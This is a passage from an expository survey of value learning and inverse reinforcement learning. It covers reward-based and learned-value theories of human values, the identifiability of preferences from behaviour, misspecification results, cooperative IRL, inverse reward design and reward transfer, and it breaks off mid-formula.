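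The argument for using this function as the target is that it describes a person's most fundamental values, while other values develop from it and depend on circumstances. To test this idea, Butlin asks whether a life that scored highly on the function would be good for the person living it. Such a life would have plenty of food, little physical suffering and, if social rewards require real relationships, good friends and family. It would also include knowledge and achievement if, as some researchers argue, progress in learning is itself rewarding.

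Butlin also gives three reasons for pessimism. One concerns the boundary between agent and environment. If the agent is a decision-making part of the brain and reward is an input to it, electrical brain stimulation could provide a high-reward life. Another is that nobody is sure how pleasure relates to reward. If pleasure *is* reward, a life of pleasant illusions in Nozick's experience machine is highly rewarding, but this doesn't follow if pleasure is only a signal of reward or only one kind of reward.

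As with Hibbard's artificial agents, both of these worries depend on whether the reward function scores events in the world or the signals they produce. For example, a function that rewards real friendship assigns no reward to stimulation that only feels like friendship.

Finally, people may not have a reward function to find. Psychologists widely accept that the human brain has several systems for learning values. If those systems use different reward functions, the person has no single reward function. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of human choice.

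Another problem remains even if everyone has exactly one reward function. Particular friendships aren't part of that function, so an AI that promoted only the function would treat it as no loss to replace a person's friends with equally rewarding strangers. Most people would object, because of values they had learned.

### Learned values

Sotala proposes that AI systems should look at learned values instead. In reinforcement learning, a state can have a high value because of the rewards it leads to, even if it isn't rewarding in itself. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards. These concepts acquire a positive or negative feeling, and the person comes to value them for their own sake. A friendship could start as valuable because of the company and the meals, and remain valuable after those rewards had stopped.

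This is partly a reaction to the economic concept of preference, which is based on what people choose, regardless of why. Sotala describes a test in which young children see a tray with five treats and another with two, and receive the treats from the tray they *don't* point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five, and so receive two, even though they understand the rule. An observer who trusted their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. More broadly, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges three assumptions behind research that learns preferences from behaviour: that people approximately maximise expected utility, that utility or reward functions can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately represent their values.

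An AI that followed Sotala's proposal would learn what a person finds rewarding, map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes and judge its own plans. If rewriting the person's brain to increase their reward would conflict with their present values, the AI would not be allowed to do it. By guiding the choice of future values, the person's present values play the same role as the present reward function does for the agents that Everitt and colleagues describe.

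The theory has trouble with feelings that people would rather not have. Sotala describes a person afraid of snakes who starts to avoid zoos, and later becomes anxious about any situation that might lead to an invitation to one. This is evidence that feelings spread from a situation to the ones that precede it, much as values do in a value function. But the person's map would then assign a negative value to seeing friends who like zoos. Sotala suggests that the AI could resolve conflicts by modelling how the person would reason about them, but notes that the answer may depend on the order in which the person considers the questions. He also acknowledges that the theory doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, and that it isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions.

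### How a person divides up the options

Butlin's reward functions and Sotala's learned values both assign numbers to stimuli, situations or concepts. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some of what people value is in the categories themselves.

A reward signal, unlike a utility, is attached only to a time. If we could record the courier's reward signal and saw a peak at 10:40, we couldn't tell from the signal whether it was for the river, her sandwich or a message from her sister. To learn what she values, we also need to know how she divides the world into states and actions, which people can do in many ways. Someone planning tomorrow might ask "should I work or relax?" or "should I stay at home or go out?", and the choice of question may change the plan.

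Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters to separate meat from dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "should I have meat or dairy?" Her old values still shape how she divides her options, and this affects what she eats, since asking "spicy or not?" could lead to a different meal.

One might reply that a person's categories are just tools for getting reward. For a designed agent, that can be true. If c is a simplified way of describing a problem, the value of using it is

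VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where U(π_c) is the expected utility of the best plan the agent can make with that description, and C(c) is the cost of the extra thinking it requires. An agent that only has to find its way out of a hedge maze needs a floor plan, and one that trims the hedges needs to know their height. A designer who knows the agent's reward function can work out the best description, so the description adds nothing to our knowledge of what the agent values.

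Aronowitz argues that human categories have other sources. In one study, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, and French also tends to use a new verb at that point. Revising categories every time values change would also take a lot of effort, so it makes sense for old divisions to persist. However, Aronowitz knows of no experiment that has tested whether past values survive in people's categories, as they do in Masha's case. The argument also applies only to agents with limited time and computing power. In some theories of ideal rationality, how an agent divides up the possibilities doesn't affect what it should do.

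The way a person divides up the options can mislead someone who infers preferences from behaviour. In another of Aronowitz's examples, Hamza wants to protect birds and is buying windows. Suppose the windows in his price range would kill the following numbers of birds each year:

| | Visible coating | Transparent coating |
|---|---|---|
| Double pane | 1 | 5 |
| Single pane | 2 | 6 |

Hamza considers only whether to buy single or double panes. Double panes kill 3 birds on average and single panes kill 4, so he orders double, and the shop delivers the transparent kind, which kills 5. An observer who models the choice as one among four windows sees that Hamza could have had a window that kills only 1, and infers that he hardly cares about birds. If the observer models only the choice Hamza considered, he appears to care about them.

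Hamza knows that visible window coatings are safer for birds, but he doesn't use that knowledge when he plans. On the usual view, he values birds and thinks about windows badly, so he should change how he thinks. Aronowitz instead calls him ambivalent if he consistently ignores distinctions that matter to birds, and says he could resolve this by changing either his categories or his explicit values. She supports this with the reverse case of Zaid, who doesn't care about birds but picks up his brother's habit of noticing what affects them. She thinks the habit gives him some reason to start caring, though she isn't sure readers will share this intuition.

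## Can preferences be told apart from false beliefs and mistakes?

Hamza ordered windows that kill birds. He may care little about birds, he may not know that the coating matters, or he may have known but not thought of it when he chose. People's actions come from their preferences, their beliefs and their way of deciding, but an observer sees only the actions.

Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted something else, such as the walk. Even an observer who knows she was hoping for a drink can't tell how much she wanted it. Suppose the walk lowers her utility by 2, a drink raises it by u, and she thinks the café is open with probability p. She goes if p × u is greater than 2, which is true if u is 3 and she is 90% sure the café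 is open, but also if u is 20 and she gives it a 15% chance.

### Agents that are still learning

An agent that doesn't yet know where the rewards are acts on the rewards it expects. Someone new to films might watch a lot of comedies before she discovers she prefers thrillers. An observer who treats her early choices as settled preferences will overestimate how much she likes comedies. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, work out what an observer can infer under two assumptions about the learner.

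The weaker assumption is only that she improves, so that her average loss per choice, compared with always choosing her best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then guess that she likes best whatever she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than her own. But the observer can't learn the rest of her preferences this way. If she watches only thrillers, she might dislike everything else or enjoy every genre equally, and no method can rule out either possibility.

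The stronger assumption is that she follows the softmax rule, using her current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the truth. She then sometimes picks options she likes less, and how often she does so shows how much less she likes them. The observer counts all her choices so far and calculates which rewards would produce those proportions. Suppose η is 1 and she likes thrillers more than comedies by 1.39, so she picks thrillers 80% of the time once she knows this. If she picks both equally often for the first 10 films and then learns her preference, she will have watched about 13 thrillers after 20 films, and the observer will estimate the difference at 0.62. After 1,000 films the estimate will be about 1.37, because the first 10 are then only 1% of her choices.

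This method requires the observer to know η. It also doesn't estimate what she believed along the way, and it doesn't cover people who never correct a false belief.

### Inferring beliefs and biases as well

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer a person's beliefs and biases together with their preferences. Their agents assign probabilities, which may be badly wrong, to states of the world and update them by Bayes' theorem. The agents may also discount hyperbolically, multiplying a utility d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures their impatience.

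Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent abandon its own plans. With k = 1 per day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. When the 30th day comes, it takes the $100 instead. This can't happen with a constant discount factor, because each extra day reduces the value by the same proportion.

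For an agent that knows the state, the value of an action d steps into a plan is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

The average covers what might happen next, including the agent's own next action, a′. A "naive" agent assumes that it will later weigh its options as it does now, while a "sophisticated" agent correctly predicts that it will be impatient again at every step. Both choose by the softmax rule. An agent that is unsure of the state also averages over the possible states.

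In the main scenario, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but eats at a donut shop on the way. An identical donut shop was closer to her starting point, so her route doesn't make sense whichever food she prefers. Hyperbolic discounting can explain it. Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 10 and a meal at the café is worth 32. At the start, the nearer donut shop is 3 steps away and the café is 9, so the donut's discounted value is 10/4 = 2.5 and the meal's is 32/10 = 3.2, and she heads for the café. Three steps later, the other donut shop is 1 step away and the café is 6. The donut's value is now 10/2 = 5 and the meal's is 32/7 ≈ 4.6, so she stops for a donut.

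Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated. She knows she would give in on the direct route, so she takes an 11-step detour that avoids the donut shop. At the start, the detour is worth 32/12 ≈ 2.7, which is still more than the nearer donut shop is worth.

An observer can also infer Alice's preferences from her route. With these distances, a naive Alice must value the café between 25 and 35. If she valued it less, she would have gone straight to the nearer donut shop, and if she valued it more, she would have walked past the second one. Evans and colleagues make this inference with Bayes' theorem. They assign a prior probability to each combination of utilities, beliefs, impatience and noise, then update those probabilities based on how well each combination predicts the route.

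An observer who doesn't know what the agent believes has more explanations to consider. Alice may not have known that the nearer donut shop was open. Beth's detour leads past a noodle shop, which is closed in one version of the scenario. If she was confident that it was open, she probably wanted noodles and settled for the café, but if she knew that it was closed, the observer can't tell from her route how much she likes noodles. The observer therefore can't work out her preferences first and her beliefs afterwards.

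Evans and colleagues also compared their model with the inferences people make:

- In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's route, after seeing earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding temptation for Beth.
- In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without having seen earlier trips. The model and the participants had the same top three kinds of explanation, and both favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over time inconsistency.
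- In the third, 50 people saw an agent choose donuts on two trips and the café on one, when it took Beth's detour. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought so.

The third result is weaker than it looks, because with 50 participants, 54% is hard to distinguish from an even split, and the proportion of people who hold a view is a different kind of quantity from one observer's degree of confidence. But a model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts, and about half the participants did not infer this. All three experiments compare the model with human judgement, which may itself be wrong and can't be checked, because the agents were fictional and had no real preferences.

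### What happens when the model leaves something out

Steinhardt and Evans use procrastination to show how misleading a simpler model can be. Someone has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last possible day. Writing has a utility of −1 for her, and an observer wants to infer how much she values having the paper done. A rational agent either starts on the first day or never does it, since waiting gains nothing. After six days of waiting, a model that treats her as rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finally writes it, the model treats the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of how much she cares ends only slightly above where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

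Suppose finishing the paper is worth 2.5 to her, which she receives one day after writing it, and k is 1. Writing today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25, and writing tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33. A naive agent therefore puts it off every day until the deadline, when she writes it because 0.25 is better than the 0 she gets for not writing it.

Steinhardt and Evans list other things an observer can get wrong:

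- What counts as an action. If someone attacks a pilot and he hits back by reflex, software that labels the blow as a choice has already assumed that it reveals something about his values.
- What the person was able to do. An observer who thinks that she could have done something, when she couldn't, may infer that she was determined not to.
- What the person knew or remembered. Someone who keeps forgetting her password may seem to enjoy resetting it. Someone who takes a useless drug may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects.
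- What the person was planning. Many records cover a large number of people briefly, so the observer sees the studying but not the exam it was for.

A model can predict behavior accurately and still contain these errors. If someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100, a model in which she enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the right goal but gets a few details of her plan wrong could score lower. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions that depend most on what she values, such as the one for day 100.

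### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

An observer could try to infer the person's whole way of deciding from the data, instead of adding biases one at a time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this doesn't work without further assumptions. Their "planner" is a rule p that turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. It contains all of a person's rationality and biases. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is trivial, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy.

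Suppose someone always drinks coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. At least three extreme accounts fit:

| Planner | Reward for the drink she takes | Reward for the other drink | Why she takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | She picks the higher reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | She picks the lower reward |
| Indifferent, with a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | The reward plays no part |

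More observations don't help, because the same construction works for a policy that covers every situation she could be in. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguity that Amin and Singh remove by changing the environment. The accounts have very different implications for someone who wants to help her. On the first, she never makes a mistake, so there is nothing to correct, while on the second she should be stopped from doing everything she does, and on the third nothing matters to her.

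Without further assumptions, a helper can't even limit how badly it might do. For every candidate reward function R, the opposite function −R is also a candidate. The closer a policy comes to the best possible result under R, the closer it comes to the worst under −R. Any policy therefore falls short of the best result under at least one of the two by at least half the difference between the best and worst results.

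Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. They argue that this favours the wrong accounts:

1. Any account that fits also yields the policy, since applying the planner to the reward function takes only a short extra instruction. No account can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
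2. Each account in the table needs only the policy and a short instruction, such as "give 1 for what the policy does and 0 for anything else". All three are therefore about as simple as an account can be.
3. If a sensible account (p, R) fits, so does its reverse, in which the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. Writing it down takes only two extra minus signs, so simplicity can't tell someone's preferences from their exact opposite.

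These results hold only for programming languages in which such basic instructions are short. One could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the three in the table. It has to specify exactly how biased the person is, and in which situations. For example, in one study, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible account would have to include such details and separate them from what the person really wants.

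Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three accounts in the table, but not mixtures of them, such as one that treats her as fully rational in some situations and as acting from habit in others.

### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observing behaviour can't supply these assumptions. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being foolish, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn just by watching. But agreement doesn't make the assumptions correct, and people don't always agree. In one comparison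 the paper cites, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

One kind of assumption limits which planners are plausible. Evans and colleagues, for example, consider only agents that try to get what they value, with some impatience, ignorance and noise. No agent in their model tries to get as little utility as possible or acts purely from habit, so Alice's route can be evidence about what she likes. But such a limit may exclude the way the person actually decides.

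Another option is to learn the planner from data in a separate step. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and found significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

Evidence from inside the agent could also help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who has a very strong hand and calls against an opponent who is playing very confidently. She may want the money and think that her cards will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him and think that his confidence means he has an even better hand. These goals are opposites in this situation. If the player is a program, we may be able to tell from its code which explanation is right. One version estimates its chance of winning from the cards and calls if that is above 50%, while the other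 estimates it from the opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%.

Reading the code this way works only if a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that, and nobody has labelled the corresponding parts of a human brain. One could also ask the player what she wanted. Her answer helps only if we make another normative assumption, that people usually know and report what they want. Without that assumption, "I wanted the money" is just more behaviour, which a fixed habit of saying so would explain equally well. Even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.

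### How wrong can the behaviour model be?

Any assumption about how people decide will be at least slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which of these errors are harmless for an observer with unlimited data. Under the stricter of its two standards, an error is harmless if the inferred reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. Under the looser standard, the two functions only need to have the same best policies.

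| What the observer gets wrong | What is still guaranteed |
|---|---|
| How noisy the agent is, under the softmax or maximum causal entropy model | The order of all policies |
| The exact choice rule, under the softmax model, if the agent still takes the best actions most often | The best policies |
| Anything at all, under the model that the agent is always optimal | Neither |
| The discount factor or the transition probabilities, under any of these models | Neither |

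The second row supports the softmax model, since it allows for many kinds of mistakes. But it doesn't cover systematic biases that lead people to choose the worse option more often, like that of the agent who prefers the café but usually eats donuts.

Skalse and Abate prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that an almost correct discount factor doesn't guarantee an almost correct reward function, contrary to what they presumed in 2022. They measure the error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies alike, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. If the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, the observer can't be sure that the error is below 0.5.

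This can happen with the person who gets a reward of 1 for each step that ends on the coast. Suppose her discount factor is really 0.90 and the observer assumes 0.91. Potential shaping at 0.91 can turn her rewards into −909 for moving to the coast and 91 for each later step there. If she discounts by 0.91, moving there for good is worth −909 + 0.91 × 91/0.09 ≈ 11, the same as with the original rewards, so the observer can't rule out the new ones. But at her real discount factor of 0.90, the move is worth −909 + 0.9 × 91/0.1 = −90 under the new rewards, and staying inland is worth 0. The observer could conclude from watching her move to the coast that she would be better off inland. An error of 0.001 can have the same effect if the potential is ten times as large.

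A small error in the observer's transition probabilities can cause a similar reversal. Suppose the observer thinks a bus is on time half the time. A reward of 1 for taking the bus then fits a passenger's behaviour as well as a reward of 1,001 when it is on time and −999 when it is late, because both average 1. If the bus is really on time 49% of the time, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages −19.

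These reward functions look absurd, and an algorithm biased toward small rewards wouldn't select them. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of their results, but the limits must not exclude the true reward function. It also isn't realistic to get people's discount factors exactly right, since published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

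Small errors in the observed behaviour can also be serious. Under the softmax rule, someone who very slightly prefers tea to coffee might choose tea 50.1% of the time, while someone who very slightly prefers coffee might choose tea 49.9% of the time. An observer who is off by 0.2 percentage points can therefore get the preference backwards. Skalse and Abate's scale treats this as the largest possible error because it ignores the strength of preferences. If the person hardly cares which drink she gets, the mistake does her little harm. But it matters if the 50.1% share comes from someone who has a strong preference and chooses very carelessly, which is also possible.

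All these results concern what an observer can guarantee in the worst case, not the usual size of the error. Skalse and Abate summarise experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) that used a range of models from behavioural psychology. The experiments confirmed that a wrong behaviour model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate.

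## Can an inferred reward be given to another agent or used in another environment?

A more accurate model of a person's behaviour lets an observer infer a more accurate reward function. The observer usually plans to give that function to a robot that will help the person, or to use it in an environment where the person has never acted. Either use can fail even if the function explains everything the person has done so far.

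### Preferences that refer to their owner

A robot that watches someone in the morning will infer that she wants coffee. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that we don't want the robot to want coffee too. Suppose the inferred function gives a reward of 1 whenever "the agent" drinks a cup. Once the robot uses this function, "the agent" refers to the robot, so if only one cup is left, the robot has a reason to drink it before she does.

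One repair is to rewrite the function so that it gives a reward when Alice drinks coffee, whoever makes it. But the robot would then treat the rewritten function as final, including any mistakes in it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead leave the reward with the person and make the robot uncertain about it. Their model, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game for two players, a human and a robot. It consists of:

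- World states, with one set of actions for the human and another for the robot.
- Transition probabilities, which depend on both players' actions.
- A set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, describes what the human wants, and it stays the same throughout the game.
- A reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which scores both players.
- A prior probability for each combination of starting state and θ.
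- A discount factor.

The human knows θ, while the robot has only a prior over it. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see each other's actions. The robot's policy can depend on the states and actions it has seen but not on the rewards. Since the robot can't read the reward as a signal, the reward works more like a utility function that the robot is unsure of, as with Dewey's value learner.

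Since θ determines the robot's score, the robot gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching it, so nobody has to program either aim separately. Ordinary IRL instead assumes that the human acts as if no robot were watching. But making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. It would be more useful to show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate.

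A small example shows why an expert demonstration may not be the best way to teach a robot. A human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

An expert who ignored the robot would make two of whichever item she preferred, and one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Suppose the robot expects this, and θ is 0.49:

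| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 in her own turn and gains 4.1 in the robot's. By the same calculation, making one of each is the better choice whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An observer who assumed she was acting as an expert would conclude that she was exactly indifferent, when she was choosing the most useful hint. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption of expert demonstration.

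They also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task, with 500 random reward functions in each condition. The expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that spot was. In their illustration, the instructive demonstration visited both areas of high reward. The robot did better on every measure after instructive demonstrations, including how much reward it lost through not knowing the true function. Teaching worked best when the robot expected somewhat imperfect behaviour. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfect behaviour, too many reward functions predicted the same route for it to tell them apart. An algorithm produced all the demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show that people teach this way.

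Finding the best pair of policies takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced that computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the human still taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

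A bigger limitation is that the best pair of policies assumes the players can agree on a strategy in advance, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program the human's policy. The game also assumes that the human knows her own θ and that it never changes, so it excludes someone who is still finding out that she prefers thrillers.

### A written reward as evidence

Inference may still be needed when people write down a reward function directly, because they write it with particular situations in mind. In the main example of *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her function doesn't penalise it, and the robot drives straight into any lava it meets.

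Inverse reward design treats the function that Alice wrote as an observation about what she wants. The assumption is that she is more likely to write a function if it leads to behaviour she would like *in the environment she had in mind*. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote, w a candidate for the weights she really wants, and M that environment. Then

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β E[w · φ(ξ)])

Here ξ is the route a robot takes in M if it follows w̃, and φ(ξ) counts the route's features, such as squares of grass. The number β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Multiplying by a prior for w gives the robot's beliefs about what she wants, as it did for the commuter's dislike of changing trains.

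Suppose β is 1 and Alice could have written only two functions, one that sends the robot round the grass and one that sends it across. She writes the first with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95%, if going round is worth 3 more to her than going across, and with probability about 5% if it is worth 3 less. So the function she wrote is good evidence that she dislikes grass. But no route in M contains any lava, so she would have been equally likely to write it whether she hated lava, loved it or didn't care, and the robot learns nothing about lava from it.

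Being uncertain about the reward isn't enough to keep the robot safe. Suppose it considers a square of lava equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, and a shortcut across the square adds 2 to the total reward. The lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among the reward functions it considers likely. In the worst case the shortcut is worth −8, so the robot goes round.

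But the candidates' scores aren't directly comparable. Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it can change which candidate gives the worst score. The robot therefore needs a common reference point. In preliminary tests, the best one was the average of the features the robot would have encountered in Alice's original environment.

The main experiments used small grids. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. A robot that took the written reward function literally entered the lava more often than one that used inverse reward design. Inverse reward design also helped when two sensors' readings matched in training but differed on lava, which one sensor read as grass and the other as the target. With this method, the robot acted cautiously and went to a target on which the readings matched.

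In harder versions the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. Inverse reward design still helped, but all the methods did much worse when software sorted each square into dirt, grass or target before scoring it. The software was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target.

The designer in these experiments was simulated, and the method assumes that her mistakes follow a simple pattern. It also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward function. Another drawback is that a robot planning for the worst case would avoid pots of gold as well as lava, because Alice's function includes neither.

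Asking the designer more questions can reduce the need for caution. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes another Alice, who wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her flight-buying program until it correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight. None of the program's mistakes involved an overnight flight, so she forgets to penalise overnight flights, and the program buys one next time.

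Her finished function shows only which flight was best among the original ones. Their method instead asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would make the program buy an $8 daytime flight and one that would make it buy a $6 overnight flight. The overnight flight is as bad for her as a $9 daytime flight, so she chooses the first function, and the program learns that she minds flying at night. She wouldn't have picked either flight from the original list, so her finished function didn't reveal this preference. In simulations, small questions like this gave better results in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers.

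### Rewards that absorb the environment

Alice left something out of her reward function. An inferred function can have the opposite problem and include facts about the place where the observer watched the person.

Suppose the person from the earlier example, who gets a reward of 1 for each step that ends on the coast and has a discount factor of 0.9, lives inland. An eastbound train takes her to the coast and a westbound train brings her back. Potential shaping can turn her rewards into 10 for taking the eastbound train, 0 for the westbound train and 0 for staying on the coast. These rewards explain her behaviour perfectly.

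Suppose the railway now swaps the two routes. She would take the westbound train, but a robot with the inferred rewards would keep riding east. It would collect 10 at every step, for a return of 100, without reaching the sea.

In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) call a reward function "disentangled" with respect to a set of possible dynamics (transition probabilities) if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under each of them. To learn such a reward, they make the inferred reward depend only on the state, so it can reward being on the coast but not taking a particular train.

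Their algorithm trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from those of an imitating policy, and adjusts the policy to make the two harder to tell apart. The classifier's judgement depends on a score for each step:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the inferred reward, and only g is used in the new environment. The other two terms have the form of potential shaping, so h can absorb whatever depends on where actions lead. If f could be any function of the state and action, training would push it towards the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking that action. It would then only describe what the expert does, like the commuter's rewards of ln 0.8 and ln 0.2.

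Fu and colleagues tested this in two tasks where the environment changed after the demonstrations:

- In a maze, the way to the goal led round the left side of a wall during training and round the right side in the test. Only the state-only reward consistently brought the agent to the goal. The alternatives encouraged it to take the old route, which was now blocked.
- A simulated four-legged "ant" learned a reward for running forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the state-only reward it learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, and scored 130 on average. A copy of the original policy scored −59, and an ant that learned from the true reward scored 316.

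The state-only reward transferred much better than the old policy, though the ant did less than half as well with it as with the true reward.

The theory needs stricter conditions. The true reward has to depend only on the state, which excludes preferences about how something gets done, such as a dislike of effort. On another simulated body, the "half-cheetah", this restriction lowered the score from 1,840 to 892 even though nothing in the environment changed. A chain of links also has to connect every pair of states in the environment, where two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step.

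The theorem also requires the result of each action to be certain, though its statement omits this condition. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows why with an example. An agent gets a reward of 1 in one of two states, but whatever it does, it has a 25% chance of being in that state next. All the conditions above are met, but its actions make no difference, so a reward of −1 for the same state explains its behaviour equally well. In an environment where the agent can choose to stay in that state, the two rewards lead to opposite choices.

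Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the example by adding a second environment, where a single action has a tiny effect on what happens next. Unlimited data from both environments would rule out the reversed reward, but with a finite number of demonstrations, the reversed reward fits both almost perfectly. The environments therefore have to be different enough, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a measure of how different that is.

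Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that any reward function disentangled from all dynamics must depend only on the state. That is too strong, because a shaped reward that also depends on the state the agent reaches next leads to the right policy under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

A fixed reward for taking the bus and one that depends on whether the bus is on time can explain a passenger's behaviour equally well in one city, but recommend different choices in another city where more buses are late. Skalse and Abate prove that if a behaviour model can't distinguish reward functions like these, a reward inferred with it isn't guaranteed to give the best policy under any other transition probabilities. Knowing both cities' timetables perfectly doesn't solve this.

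More demonstrations in other environments can help, but an expert's time is expensive. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where the expert demonstrates. The learner first tries each available environment, then picks the one it expects to reveal most about the parts of the reward it is still unsure of. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how noisy the expert is. They also allow for an error that more data can't remove when the new environment differs from all the available ones.

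### Means treated as ends

An inferred reward can be dangerous even in the same environment if it includes things a person wants only as a means to something else. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

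One might expect this confusion to be harmless, since an assistant that values Alice's means as well as her ends should do things in much the way she would. Marklund and colleagues show that it can lead to the worst possible behaviour. Their example has three states, which we can think of as a robot picking fruit for Alice:

- Waiting on the ground, with a reward of 0. Each day there is a chance ε that a fruit ripens and the robot can climb the ladder.
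- Standing on the ladder, with a reward of −1. The robot can stay there or pick the fruit.
- Delivering the fruit, with a reward of M. The robot then goes back to the ground.

The goal is to maximise the average reward per day. The best policy is to climb and pick whenever possible, which yields

ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

With ε = 1/15 and M = 20, a fruit takes 17 days on average and yields a reward of 19, or about 1.12 a day. The worst policy is to climb the ladder and stay there, which yields −1 a day.

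Being on the ladder is unpleasant but promising. Its value, in the sense of expected future reward, is about 16.8 higher than that of waiting on the ground. Suppose the robot's reward function r̂ mixes the true reward r with this value V:

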